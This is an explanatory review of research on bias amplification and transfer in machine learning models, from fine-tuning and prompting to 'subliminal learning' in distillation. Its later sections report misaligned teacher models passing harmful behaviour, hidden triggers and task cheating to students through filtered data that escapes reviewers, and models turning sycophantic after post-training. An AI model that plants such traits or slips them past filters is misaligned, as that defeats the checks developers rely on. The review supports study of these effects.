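In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) found that a model can favour one class even when both classes are equally common in the data. They created artificial data with one strong feature pointing to each class and 1,000 weak features that all pointed to class 1. The ideal classifier would have predicted each class half the time. A model trained by gradient descent predicted class 1 about 74% of the time, because it gave each weak feature slightly too much weight and these errors added up.

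The excess shrank as the training set grew, and it also depended on the algorithm. A support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, had the same bias when trained by gradient descent but little bias when trained by a different method.

Removing weak features from a trained model can reduce the problem without making the model less accurate. Leino and colleagues trained a network to predict whether annotators had labelled photographs of celebrities "attractive", as they had for about half the photographs. The network predicted "attractive" 7.7 percentage points too often. Removing the least influential features from its final layer cut this to 0.2 points, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%.

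These figures measure how often the model predicts a class, and Leino and colleagues did not compare men with women. The same error would produce a gap between groups if the overweighted features were more common in one group, as with the weak proxies in CVs.

The results differ in how much balance they allow:

| Work | Are the groups equal in size? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and Sagun | Yes | Joint training can widen an accuracy gap |
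| Subramonian and colleagues | They can be | The gap can widen or narrow, depending on the model and data |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes for the shortcut, no for the change of favoured group | Bias changes during training |
| Bachoc and colleagues | No | A small group needs more training |
| Leino and colleagues | The classes are equal, and there are no groups | The model predicts one class too often |

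### Effects of the starting point, compression and privacy

*Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proved that design choices such as the number of layers can lead an untrained network to put every example in the same class. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) studied balanced classes and found that the resulting difference in accuracy persisted early in training. The order of the layers affected how uneven the first guesses were. The favoured class is random, so this doesn't consistently harm one group, but a developer who chooses settings from early results may select a model that is accurate mainly for one class.

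Image generators also have a setting, called guidance, that controls how strongly the prompt shapes the picture. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports that, in a test with coloured digits, colour proportions stayed within about 2 percentage points of the training data with guidance off, and the difference grew as guidance increased. The training proportions ranged from 20% to 80%, so most of this amplification started from unbalanced data.

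Compressing a finished model can harm small groups too. In the pruning experiment described earlier, most of the damage fell on attributes that were rare in the training data.

Privacy-preserving training can have a similar effect. The standard method limits how much each example can change the parameters at each step, then adds random noise so that nobody can reconstruct an individual's record. Suppose each example can contribute at most 1 unit and the noise is typically 50 units. A pattern shared by 900 people can then reach 18 times the noise, while one shared by 100 people can reach only twice the noise. The limit can also disadvantage one group when groups are equal in size, because examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to produce the largest changes, which the limit reduces most. A group with more of these examples loses more of what the model could have learned from it.

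### Whether this is a data bias after all

There is good evidence that the data can be part of the problem even when groups are equal in size, since older skin or some faces may be harder to classify. Bell and Sagun found that different models tended to have trouble with the same pairs of categories, though to varying degrees. Groups of equal size can also differ in what their images contain. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) reports that having the same number of people from each ethnic group does not make a face dataset balanced, because people within a group vary in how strongly they resemble its typical members. Bell and Sagun matched the FairFace groups by age but not by lighting, pose or picture quality.

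However, the amplification factor already accounts for much of this. If one group's photographs are blurry, a model trained on that group alone will also perform poorly, and the estimated gap will be larger. A k above 1 means that joint training widened the gap beyond that estimate. Since k was 1.19 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 for LeNet on tasks from the same photographs, the data alone cannot explain the amplification.

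Comparing algorithms on the same data leads to the same conclusion, as the two support vector machines showed. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) gives another example, from neural networks that compress face photographs. Training only on African faces reduced racial bias in one network but made no significant difference in others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls the general problem learning bias, where design choices suit some groups better than others even though the dataset itself is unbiased.

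The objection still holds for most of the gap in Bell and Sagun's experiments. When k is 1.19, an estimated gap of 10 points becomes an observed gap of 11.9, so joint training accounts for only 16% of the observed gap. The other 84% would remain if each group had its own model of the same kind. Better pictures or more examples might reduce that part. A different architecture might too, because the estimated gap also depends on the model.

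## Bias carried over from pre-training into a cleaned task

Many developers download a pre-trained model, so they can clean only the fine-tuning data and not the data from which the model learned most. The pre-training data may be secret, and even when they are public, changing them would mean repeating the most expensive stage of training. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, add that harms usually depend on the application, so they are easier to identify once the developer knows what the model is for.

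A bias in the starting model can survive fine-tuning on cleaned data, which researchers call bias transfer.

### How an old association survives

Suppose a model learned to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which dogs often appeared with people. It computes a score

s = w₁ × (dog-like features) + w₂ × (person present)

and converts it into the probability of a dog, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Pre-training has set w₂ to 2. A developer then fine-tunes the model on photographs that contain no people. Each photograph changes each weight in proportion to

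(σ(s) − y) × x,

where y is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and x is the value of the feature that the weight multiplies. "Person present" is 0 in every photograph, so w₂ stays at 2. The finished model may classify all the new photographs correctly. But if a person stands next to an animal that the model would otherwise have rated 50% likely to be a dog, the probability jumps to 88%.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use the general form of this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* Fine-tuning changes a linear model only in directions that occur in the new data, so it does not change associations in other directions.

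If the new photographs showed people equally often with cats and dogs, a large w₂ would cause errors, and training would reduce w₂ if it were able to change it. To save computation, developers often freeze most of a network and retrain only its last layer (fixed-feature transfer). Suppose the frozen layers pass on only the sum of the two features. The last layer can give that sum more or less weight, but it can't ignore the person without also ignoring the dog. Full fine-tuning retrains every layer, so it doesn't have this limitation.

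### Planted and natural biases in image classifiers

Salman and colleagues first planted a controlled bias. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and pre-trained classifiers on it. They then adapted the classifiers to other collections without squares and measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified picture caused an error. In fixed-feature transfer, the planted bias carried over to every new task they tested. It also carried over after full fine-tuning, though less strongly, and it was weaker in other network designs than in the ResNet-18 used in most experiments. Marking a small share of the dog photographs was enough to transfer the bias, and marking more did not consistently increase the transfer.

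The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding squares at random to all classes in the new data. Full fine-tuning on these pictures eliminated it, but fixed-feature transfer left some of it in place.

Natural associations also survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, the pre-training photographs showed dogs, but not cats, with people. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on photographs of 485 dogs and 485 cats, all without people. As the linear example predicts, the model remained highly sensitive to people, even when the researchers retrained every layer.

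Another experiment used celebrity faces labelled young or old. In the pre-training set, 80% of the young faces were women and 80% of the old ones were men. The fine-tuning sets had equal numbers of young and old faces within each sex. Models pre-trained on the biased set still linked men with old age more strongly than models that started without this bias, even after full fine-tuning on 10,000 faces, half of them men.

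ImageNet also contains biases that nobody planted. Salman and colleagues drew a chain-link pattern over pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories and no fences. The predictions of models pre-trained on ImageNet shifted heavily towards one category, while those of models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so even a large fine-tuning set can leave an association in place if nothing in the set contradicts it. However, few ordinary pictures have a fence drawn over them, so this test reveals a hidden sensitivity rather than a gap between groups in everyday use.

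### When the task data contain the same prejudice

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, to predict people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she". They also fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and that model wrongly flagged many harmless comments that mentioned terms such as "gay".

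Reducing the bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning barely helped. The ratio for surgeons stayed at 1.3, and models without any pre-training had similar gaps between occupations. A regression linked the gaps mainly to the task data. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. Reducing RoBERTa's gender association by as much as the debiasing method had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

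Cleaning the task data barely helped either. After Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the gaps still correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. For the toxicity task, they deleted comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms. The table shows how closely each model's bias across those terms matched that of the ordinary pre-trained model.

| | Comments unchanged | All mentions deleted |
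|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the reference) | 0.93 |
| Not pre-trained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the model had neither source of the prejudice, which is why cleaning just one achieved so little. Steed and colleagues' RoBERTa model classified "gay" as toxic even when the word appeared alone. They suspect that the word was often used as an insult in RoBERTa's pre-training data.

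Deleting only the toxic comments also preserved the pattern, with a correlation of 0.99, even though harmless uses of each term remained in the data. Identity terms were rare in the dataset, so there may have been too few harmless uses to counteract the pattern. The correlations measure the pattern of bias across terms, not its size, and deletion did help somewhat. In pre-trained models, a 10% decrease in mentions of a term went with a 7.2% decrease in false alarms. Skipping pre-training was not practical, because accuracy on the toxicity task fell from 94% to 67% without it.

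Pre-training can also protect a model from bias. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) examines models fine-tuned on text datasets that the researchers had reweighted to weaken misleading links between words and labels. It reports strong evidence of remaining bias on two datasets. On a third, only the models trained from scratch were clearly biased.

### Overwriting an inherited bias

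Wang and Russakovsky studied when an inherited bias matters. They made a deliberately biased image model by pre-training it to tell men from women, and three less biased ones by pre-training them to recognise other attributes, such as hats. They then fine-tuned every layer of each model on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise 11 further attributes, and measured the gap in false alarms between men and women. The biased model had a larger gap than the others for only four of the 11 attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes.

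Bias was more likely to transfer when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to recognise than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning pictures. The starting model made no difference once there were about 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

Wang and Russakovsky then changed the mix of fine-tuning images. In the test data, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The table gives the results for MoCo, a widely used pre-trained model.

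| Women among people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data | AUC | Extra false alarms for men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Reweighting existing pictures instead of collecting new ones also helped, but the gap was still 17 points at the 40% setting. Some of the improvement must have come from weakening the correlation in the fine-tuning data, so this test does not isolate the bias inherited from pre-training.

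A test with household objects compares more directly the effects of changing the starting model and changing the fine-tuning data. Models had to recognise objects in Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different income levels. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a model pre-trained on ImageNet was 8.4% accurate, and one pre-trained on GeoDE, a geographically diverse collection, was 13.1% accurate. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, about 13 more photographs, increased the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%. All these accuracies are low, but the extra Dollar Street photographs helped more than the more diverse pre-training set.

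### Why the experiments disagree

Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow square result, but other biases persisted even when no layers were frozen during fine-tuning.

| Inherited association | Did the new data contradict it? | After retraining the last layer | After retraining all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
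| Yellow square, absent from the new data | No | Remained | Remained, but weaker |
| Yellow square, added at random | Yes | Partly remained | Removed |
| People with dogs | No | Remained | Remained |
| Chain-link pattern | No | Remained | Remained |
| Men with old age | Yes | Remained | Partly remained |

Most of the results are consistent with the idea that training removes an association only if the new data contradict it and training can change the layers that encode it. The case in which harmless comments about gay people were rare suggests that the amount of contradictory data also matters. The last row is harder to explain because it involved 10,000 faces, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for eye bags, though the two studies used different networks, tasks and training settings.

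Developers have reason to be careful when deleting fine-tuning data, because removing every mention of a group also removes the examples that could correct what the starting model learned about that group.

### When language models acquire stereotypes

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed bias from the beginning of training. They tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved as it trains. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of language models whose developers published their checkpoints.

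Their main benchmarks compare pairs of sentences. CrowS-Pairs includes "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length, so a model with no overall preference should score 50%. StereoSet works similarly. One of its pairs describes girls as "soft" in one sentence and "determined" in the other.

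The table shows the CrowS-Pairs scores for the OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters.

| Point in training | Share of pre-training completed | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| End of pre-training | 100% | 59.7% |
| After post-training | 100% | 59.7% |

Almost nine-tenths of the rise in bias during pre-training came in the first 7%. The later increase of 1.6 points is smaller than the margin of error for a single score, about 2.4 points. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia also acquired most of their bias early.

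Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are common word patterns, and learning common word patterns is how a model learns language. To test this, they measured how strongly words were associated in the pre-training text:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Here u might be "Italy" and v "lazy", and P(u, v) is how often they occur within 40 words of each other. If they co-occur twice as often as expected by chance, the PMI is 1. The researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and the opposite word, such as "diligent", and compared the difference with the model's preference. From step 2,000 onwards, models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly when the difference in the text was larger, even after the researchers accounted for word frequency and sentence length.

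This is better evidence than their finding that bias scores and language ability rose together, since any two quantities that increase during training will correlate. It still doesn't prove that the word patterns cause the bias, because nobody retrained the models on text with different patterns.

### What the benchmarks measure

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, reviewed four bias benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and found that they often lack a clear account of what they measure. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) also describes considerable noise in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports its own check, in which crowdworkers validated 80% of the examples sampled from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of those from StereoSet. Yahia and colleagues used a version of CrowS-Pairs with some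 pairs revised, but other limits remain. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that CrowS-Pairs concentrates on American stereotypes and that its short, isolated sentences cannot capture bias that depends on context.

The untrained model scored 20.7% on religion and 28.0% on sexual orientation, even though its parameters were random and it could not have learned any stereotypes. Accidental features of the sentences, such as word length, probably explain these scores. A score of 50% is therefore not a reliable neutral point for every type of bias. By the end of pre-training, the religion score was 43.2%, which would normally count as a preference against stereotypes, although training had moved the model more than 22 points towards them.

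Benchmarks that ask questions have their own difficulties. BBQ describes, for example, a janitor and a scientist and asks which of them failed classes at school. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is that it is unknown. The bias score is

2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1.

Yahia and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters. A model that always answers "A" will pick the stereotyped person about as often as the other person, because BBQ spreads the answers evenly over the letters. Its bias score will be close to zero, whatever associations it has learned.

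### Different data and different random seeds

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size, each trained on a different data recipe, to test whether the choice of pre-training data affects bias. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, and no simple rule explained the differences. Removing Reddit posts from one corpus brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions.

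Quality filters, which can themselves shift the balance between groups, also had mixed effects:

| Corpus and filter | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by the DCLM quality classifier | 56.05% | 59.75% | +3.70 points |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the same classifier | 59.15% | 57.30% | −1.85 points |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by an educational-quality classifier | 59.15% | 52.00% | −7.15 points |

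The 95% confidence intervals overlap for the first two comparisons, and the StereoSet score rose in both. The third change is large enough to stand out, but the StereoSet score fell by only about 2 points.

Each recipe also had only one training run in this comparison, and scores can vary from run to run. In another part of the study, Yahia and colleagues tested ten smaller Pythia models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which determine the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.94 points, slightly more than the apparent effect of the filter on Falcon+CC.

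Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, from 45.83% to 65.28%. But that category has only 72 pairs, so the range amounts to 14 pairs. The standard deviation across seeds was 5.9 points, close to the roughly 5.8 points expected if ten models had chosen between the sentences at random with a slight lean toward one side. The variation is therefore weak evidence that some seeds produce fairer models. The seed closest to 50% on one benchmark was also not the closest on the other.

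### How much post-training changes

The total score can stay the same while scores for particular stereotypes change. Between the end of pre-training and the final OLMo 2 model, the race score fell from 59.5% to 56.3%, while the physical appearance score rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, an increase of six pairs.

To see whether post-training had changed how the models produce stereotypes, Yahia and colleagues added noise to a model's encoding of the group word, such as "Italy". This weakened its preference for one sentence over the other. They then restored the original internal numbers at one position in the network and measured how much of the preference returned:

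(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the preference was 0.4 originally, 0.1 with noise and 0.25 after the repair, half of the lost preference had returned. The same positions mattered before and after post-training in three pairs of small models. The researchers could also insert numbers from the pre-trained model into the post-trained one, or the reverse, and recover about as much. Post-training seems to have kept the old representation and adjusted how strongly it affected the output. For professions, the preference for stereotypes rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

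Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pre-training, but their evidence supports only the claim that ordinary post-training left these scores mostly unchanged. They did not test post-training designed to reduce stereotypes, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Sentence probabilities also differ from a chatbot's answers, and aligned models can pass direct tests of bias while failing indirect ones.

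Swapping the fine-tuning data between models gives more direct evidence that pre-training matters. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two pre-trained models and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Most of these biases do not concern social groups. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that models pre-trained on more positive accounts of AI behaviour remained better aligned after identical post-training.

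But post-training can also add a bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines models that abandon an answer they know when the prompt contains a misleading cue. One OLMo 2 model did this 5.3% of the time before post-training and 57.7% after the first post-training stage. The pre-trained model also had only a weak internal trace of this tendency, so testing it would have missed most of the problem.

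### Adapting a model with prompts alone

Some developers cannot fine-tune a model because they lack the data, the computing power, the expertise or access to its parameters. They adapt it by writing instructions instead, which leave everything it learned in place. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether gender bias persists when a model is adapted this way, using four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

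They used WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. The bias for an occupation is the rate at which the model picks it when the pronoun is male, minus the rate when it is female. The model's overall bias is the average size of this difference over 40 occupations. WinoBias is another benchmark that Blodgett and colleagues criticised, and its stereotypes come from American employment statistics.

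The researchers compared each model's bias when it continued a text with its bias when it answered a multiple-choice prompt. Across occupations, the two had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The bias could still shrink, since halving it for every occupation would give a correlation of 1. In Llama 3 70B, it fell from 22.0% when the model continued a text to 9.9% when it was prompted. The prompted model's bias was 17.1% on sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person and 2.7% on sentences where the grammar determined which person it meant. Like the face generators given very blurred pictures, the model relied most on learned associations when the input contained little other useful information.

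Sivakumar and colleagues then tried prompts intended to reduce the bias. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy measured on the unambiguous sentences:

| Addition to the prompt | Overall bias | Correlation with the original bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| An instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| A request to reconsider the answer | 29.6% | 0.97 | 93.6% |
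| A first attempt with neutral placeholders | 5.7% | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| A claim that most people in each job are of the less expected sex | 9.3% | −0.47 | 96.0% |
| The same claim about all people in each job | 18.1% | −0.62 | 87.9% |

The negative correlations mean that the last two prompts partly reversed the stereotypes, so the model tended to link many jobs with the sex opposite to the stereotype. Worked examples also helped. With 100 that contradicted stereotypes, mostly from the occupations with the worst bias, the overall figure fell to 15.1%, but accuracy dropped to 87.7%.

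None of these methods worked reliably on every model. With neutral placeholders, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three models. The claim about all people in each job reversed the pattern in Llama 3 70B and Mistral, but in Falcon the correlation was still 0.87. Developers who switch models therefore have to retest the debiasing prompt.

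## Traits passed on through training data written by another model

Developers often have an existing model write training data for a new one. Training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs is called distillation, and it can give a cheaper model much of the teacher's ability. It also looks like a convenient form of data cleaning, because the developer chooses the topics, generates as many examples as needed and filters out any that are wrong or offensive. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that such data have a reputation for being "cleaner" and easier to control than text from the web.

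A filter can remove only what it can detect, but a model trained on data written by another model can pick up one of that model's traits even when neither people nor other models can find any sign of the trait in the data.

### Owls and number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave this effect its name. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Instruct a model to love owls. This is the teacher.
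2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. This is the student.
4. Ask the student in many different ways for its favourite animal.

The experiment also worked with other animals and with trees. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the rates for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that served as both teacher and student. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The control is needed because fine-tuning on numbers might itself change a model's answers about animals.

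The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. In another version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. The same happened when a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems and a filter kept only correct and harmless solutions.

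Poor filtering could have explained these results, so Cloud and colleagues searched the data for hidden references. They read many examples themselves and had language models look for the trait, but neither method reliably found it. They also found that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preference to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the numbers had contained references to owls that any model could learn from, both students should have learned the preference.

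GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. The version published in Nature in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore loosens the condition for passing on traits slightly, so that the two base models must be either the same or "behaviourally matched".

### Why a shared starting point matters

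Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this condition. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates it in a form that takes only a few steps. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters then change by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly.

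1. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd.
2. The student trains to reduce this difference. If the loss is half the squared difference, one step of gradient descent changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size.
3. Multiplying this step by d shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction. The product is η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖², which is η times the squared length of Jd.
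4. A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It points at least partly towards the teacher whenever the change d has any effect on the outputs.

The argument holds whatever the teacher's outputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through one gradient step, the direction of that step, d, is the one in which the trait grows fastest. A small step by the student therefore strengthens the trait in the student too if its dot product with d is positive.

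Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its number output is 2a + b and its owl score is a. Training raises the teacher's a by 0.1, so its number output rises by 0.2. The student receives only the number output and could match it by changing either parameter. Gradient descent changes a twice as much as b, because the output is twice as sensitive to a, and it stops when a has risen by 0.08 and b by 0.04. The student now has 80% of the teacher's increase in owl score. In a model whose number output depended on other parameters, matching the same 0.2 might not change the owl score.

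The theorem covers only one small step. Zhang and Chen point out that J changes as training moves the parameters, so later steps need not point towards the teacher. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a small network throughout training. The network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher and student started from the same parameters. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

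Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The student's update helped with digit recognition in 78% of the steps, though only slightly (the average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. The accumulation of these small improvements therefore accounted for nearly all of the transfer in this network.

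The amount of a trait passed on can be close to zero. Zhang and Chen trained teacher models to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained student models only on the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, passed on almost none of the confusion, but a narrow network of a simpler type passed on about 41% of it.

The theorem does not apply directly to the owl experiment, because the teacher was only given an instruction, so its parameters are the same as the student's and d is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal representation. Fine-tuning on the teacher's number sequences gave the student a similar vector, and cancelling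 that vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four of the 16 animals they tested in Qwen, adding the vector did not make the model name the animal, and the student did not acquire any of those four preferences.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, saves memory by freezing the model's original weights W₀ and training a small addition:

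W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α scales the addition, and the rank r limits how many directions the addition can use. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, LoRA with rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned open models on 10,000 number sequences and varied the rank. In Qwen2.5, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

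They also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A student fine-tuned under Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The model's rate before fine-tuning was 9%. The trait had become tied to the text present during fine-tuning.

These results cannot show whether GPT-4.1 acquires traits only through LoRA, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is widely used, so even an effect confined to it would matter to many developers.

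Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied directly in November 2026 with *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They noticed that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, for every rank. Low ranks need a higher rate, so those students had barely changed. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights retrained.

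However, full retraining also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 different examples. Repeating 10,000 examples up to 40 times did not have the same effect at the higher ranks. Transfer therefore does not require LoRA, though LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Penalties that keep the weights from changing much also increased transfer, even though developers use them to limit side effects. Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that produced the most transfer in each case, so an ordinary training run might show less.

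The reply does not refute the finding about system prompts, and the effect is unreliable in other ways too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing a teacher model to have a preference produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) adds letter counting, a hidden trigger for a behaviour and a tendency to cheat on tasks to the list of traits that can transfer, but describes the effect as sensitive to the exact setup.

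### Whether social bias passes on in the same way

A student model can acquire social bias from filtered data, at least if someone has deliberately made the teacher model prejudiced. Cho and colleagues tested this with four stereotypes, about Muslims, poor people, Black people and men as leaders. The teachers wrote stories, code and solutions to maths problems. Filters then discarded every example that referred to the targeted group, even indirectly.

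The researchers fine-tuned students on what remained and tested them with BBQ, a benchmark in which the correct answer to an ambiguous question is "unknown". Their score is the preference for stereotyped answers multiplied by the share of questions answered wrongly, on a scale up to 100. The table shows the increase in this score, averaged across the four stereotypes.

| Student | Trained on stories | Trained on programs |
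|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | +16.4 | +5.5 |

Most of these figures are the highest values reached during training, which makes the effect look larger. Measured at a fixed point, after three passes over the stories, Llama's increase was still 21.6. The change was also specific to the targeted group. When the stereotype concerned Muslims, Llama's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 after three passes, while its average score for other religious groups fell by 3.0. Maths solutions had almost no effect in the models tested (the largest increase was 2.5), probably because a fixed answer leaves little room for the text to vary.

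The result does not show that an ordinary assistant passes on its everyday biases. When Cho and colleagues used a teacher model they had not first made misaligned, the Llama student's bias score fell by 3 to 8 points. This is reassuring for developers who distil from a well-behaved model, but the finding covers only four stereotypes and one student model.

It is also unclear whether the stories worked in the same way as the number sequences. Students learned more from a teacher in their own model family, as the theorem suggests. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 with stories from a Mistral teacher and by 6.6 with stories from a Llama teacher. But the score still rose with the Llama teacher, and stories can contain faint hints that a filter misses. Feng and colleagues describe a related case in which traits passed between different models through filtered answers to everyday questions. Later investigators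 found subtle traces of these traits that people and language models could often identify.

Stereotypes that were probably in the student's pre-training data were much easier to pass on than their opposites. After the student was trained on data from a teacher with a common stereotype, the share of its free-form answers that another model judged biased rose by 26 to 62 percentage points. When the teacher had a reversed stereotype, such as one describing Black people as academic, the share of answers expressing it rose by only 2 to 5 points. The teacher's data may therefore mostly strengthen associations that post-training left in place.

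Testing the whole dataset sometimes revealed the problem, though reading individual examples would not have. Cho and colleagues measured how much the probability a model assigned to the text rose when they first gave it a sentence stating the suspected stereotype, and compared this with the effect of 20 neutral sentences. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype. An auditor also has to know which stereotype to test for.

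### Repeated training on a model's own text

The teacher's text can also become training data for its successors, either because a developer chooses to use it or because web scrapers collect it. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) study this process in *Fairness Feedback Loops* and argue that it amplifies bias.

A small group can disappear this way even if every model copies the proportions in its data correctly. Suppose 2 of 1,000 biographies describe people from a certain minority. A model learns this share and writes 1,000 new biographies, each with a 0.2% chance of describing someone from the group. The chance that none does is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. In that case, the next model would have no examples to learn from, and the group could not return without new data. If each model trains only on the previous model's text, the group has about a 54% chance of vanishing within five generations.

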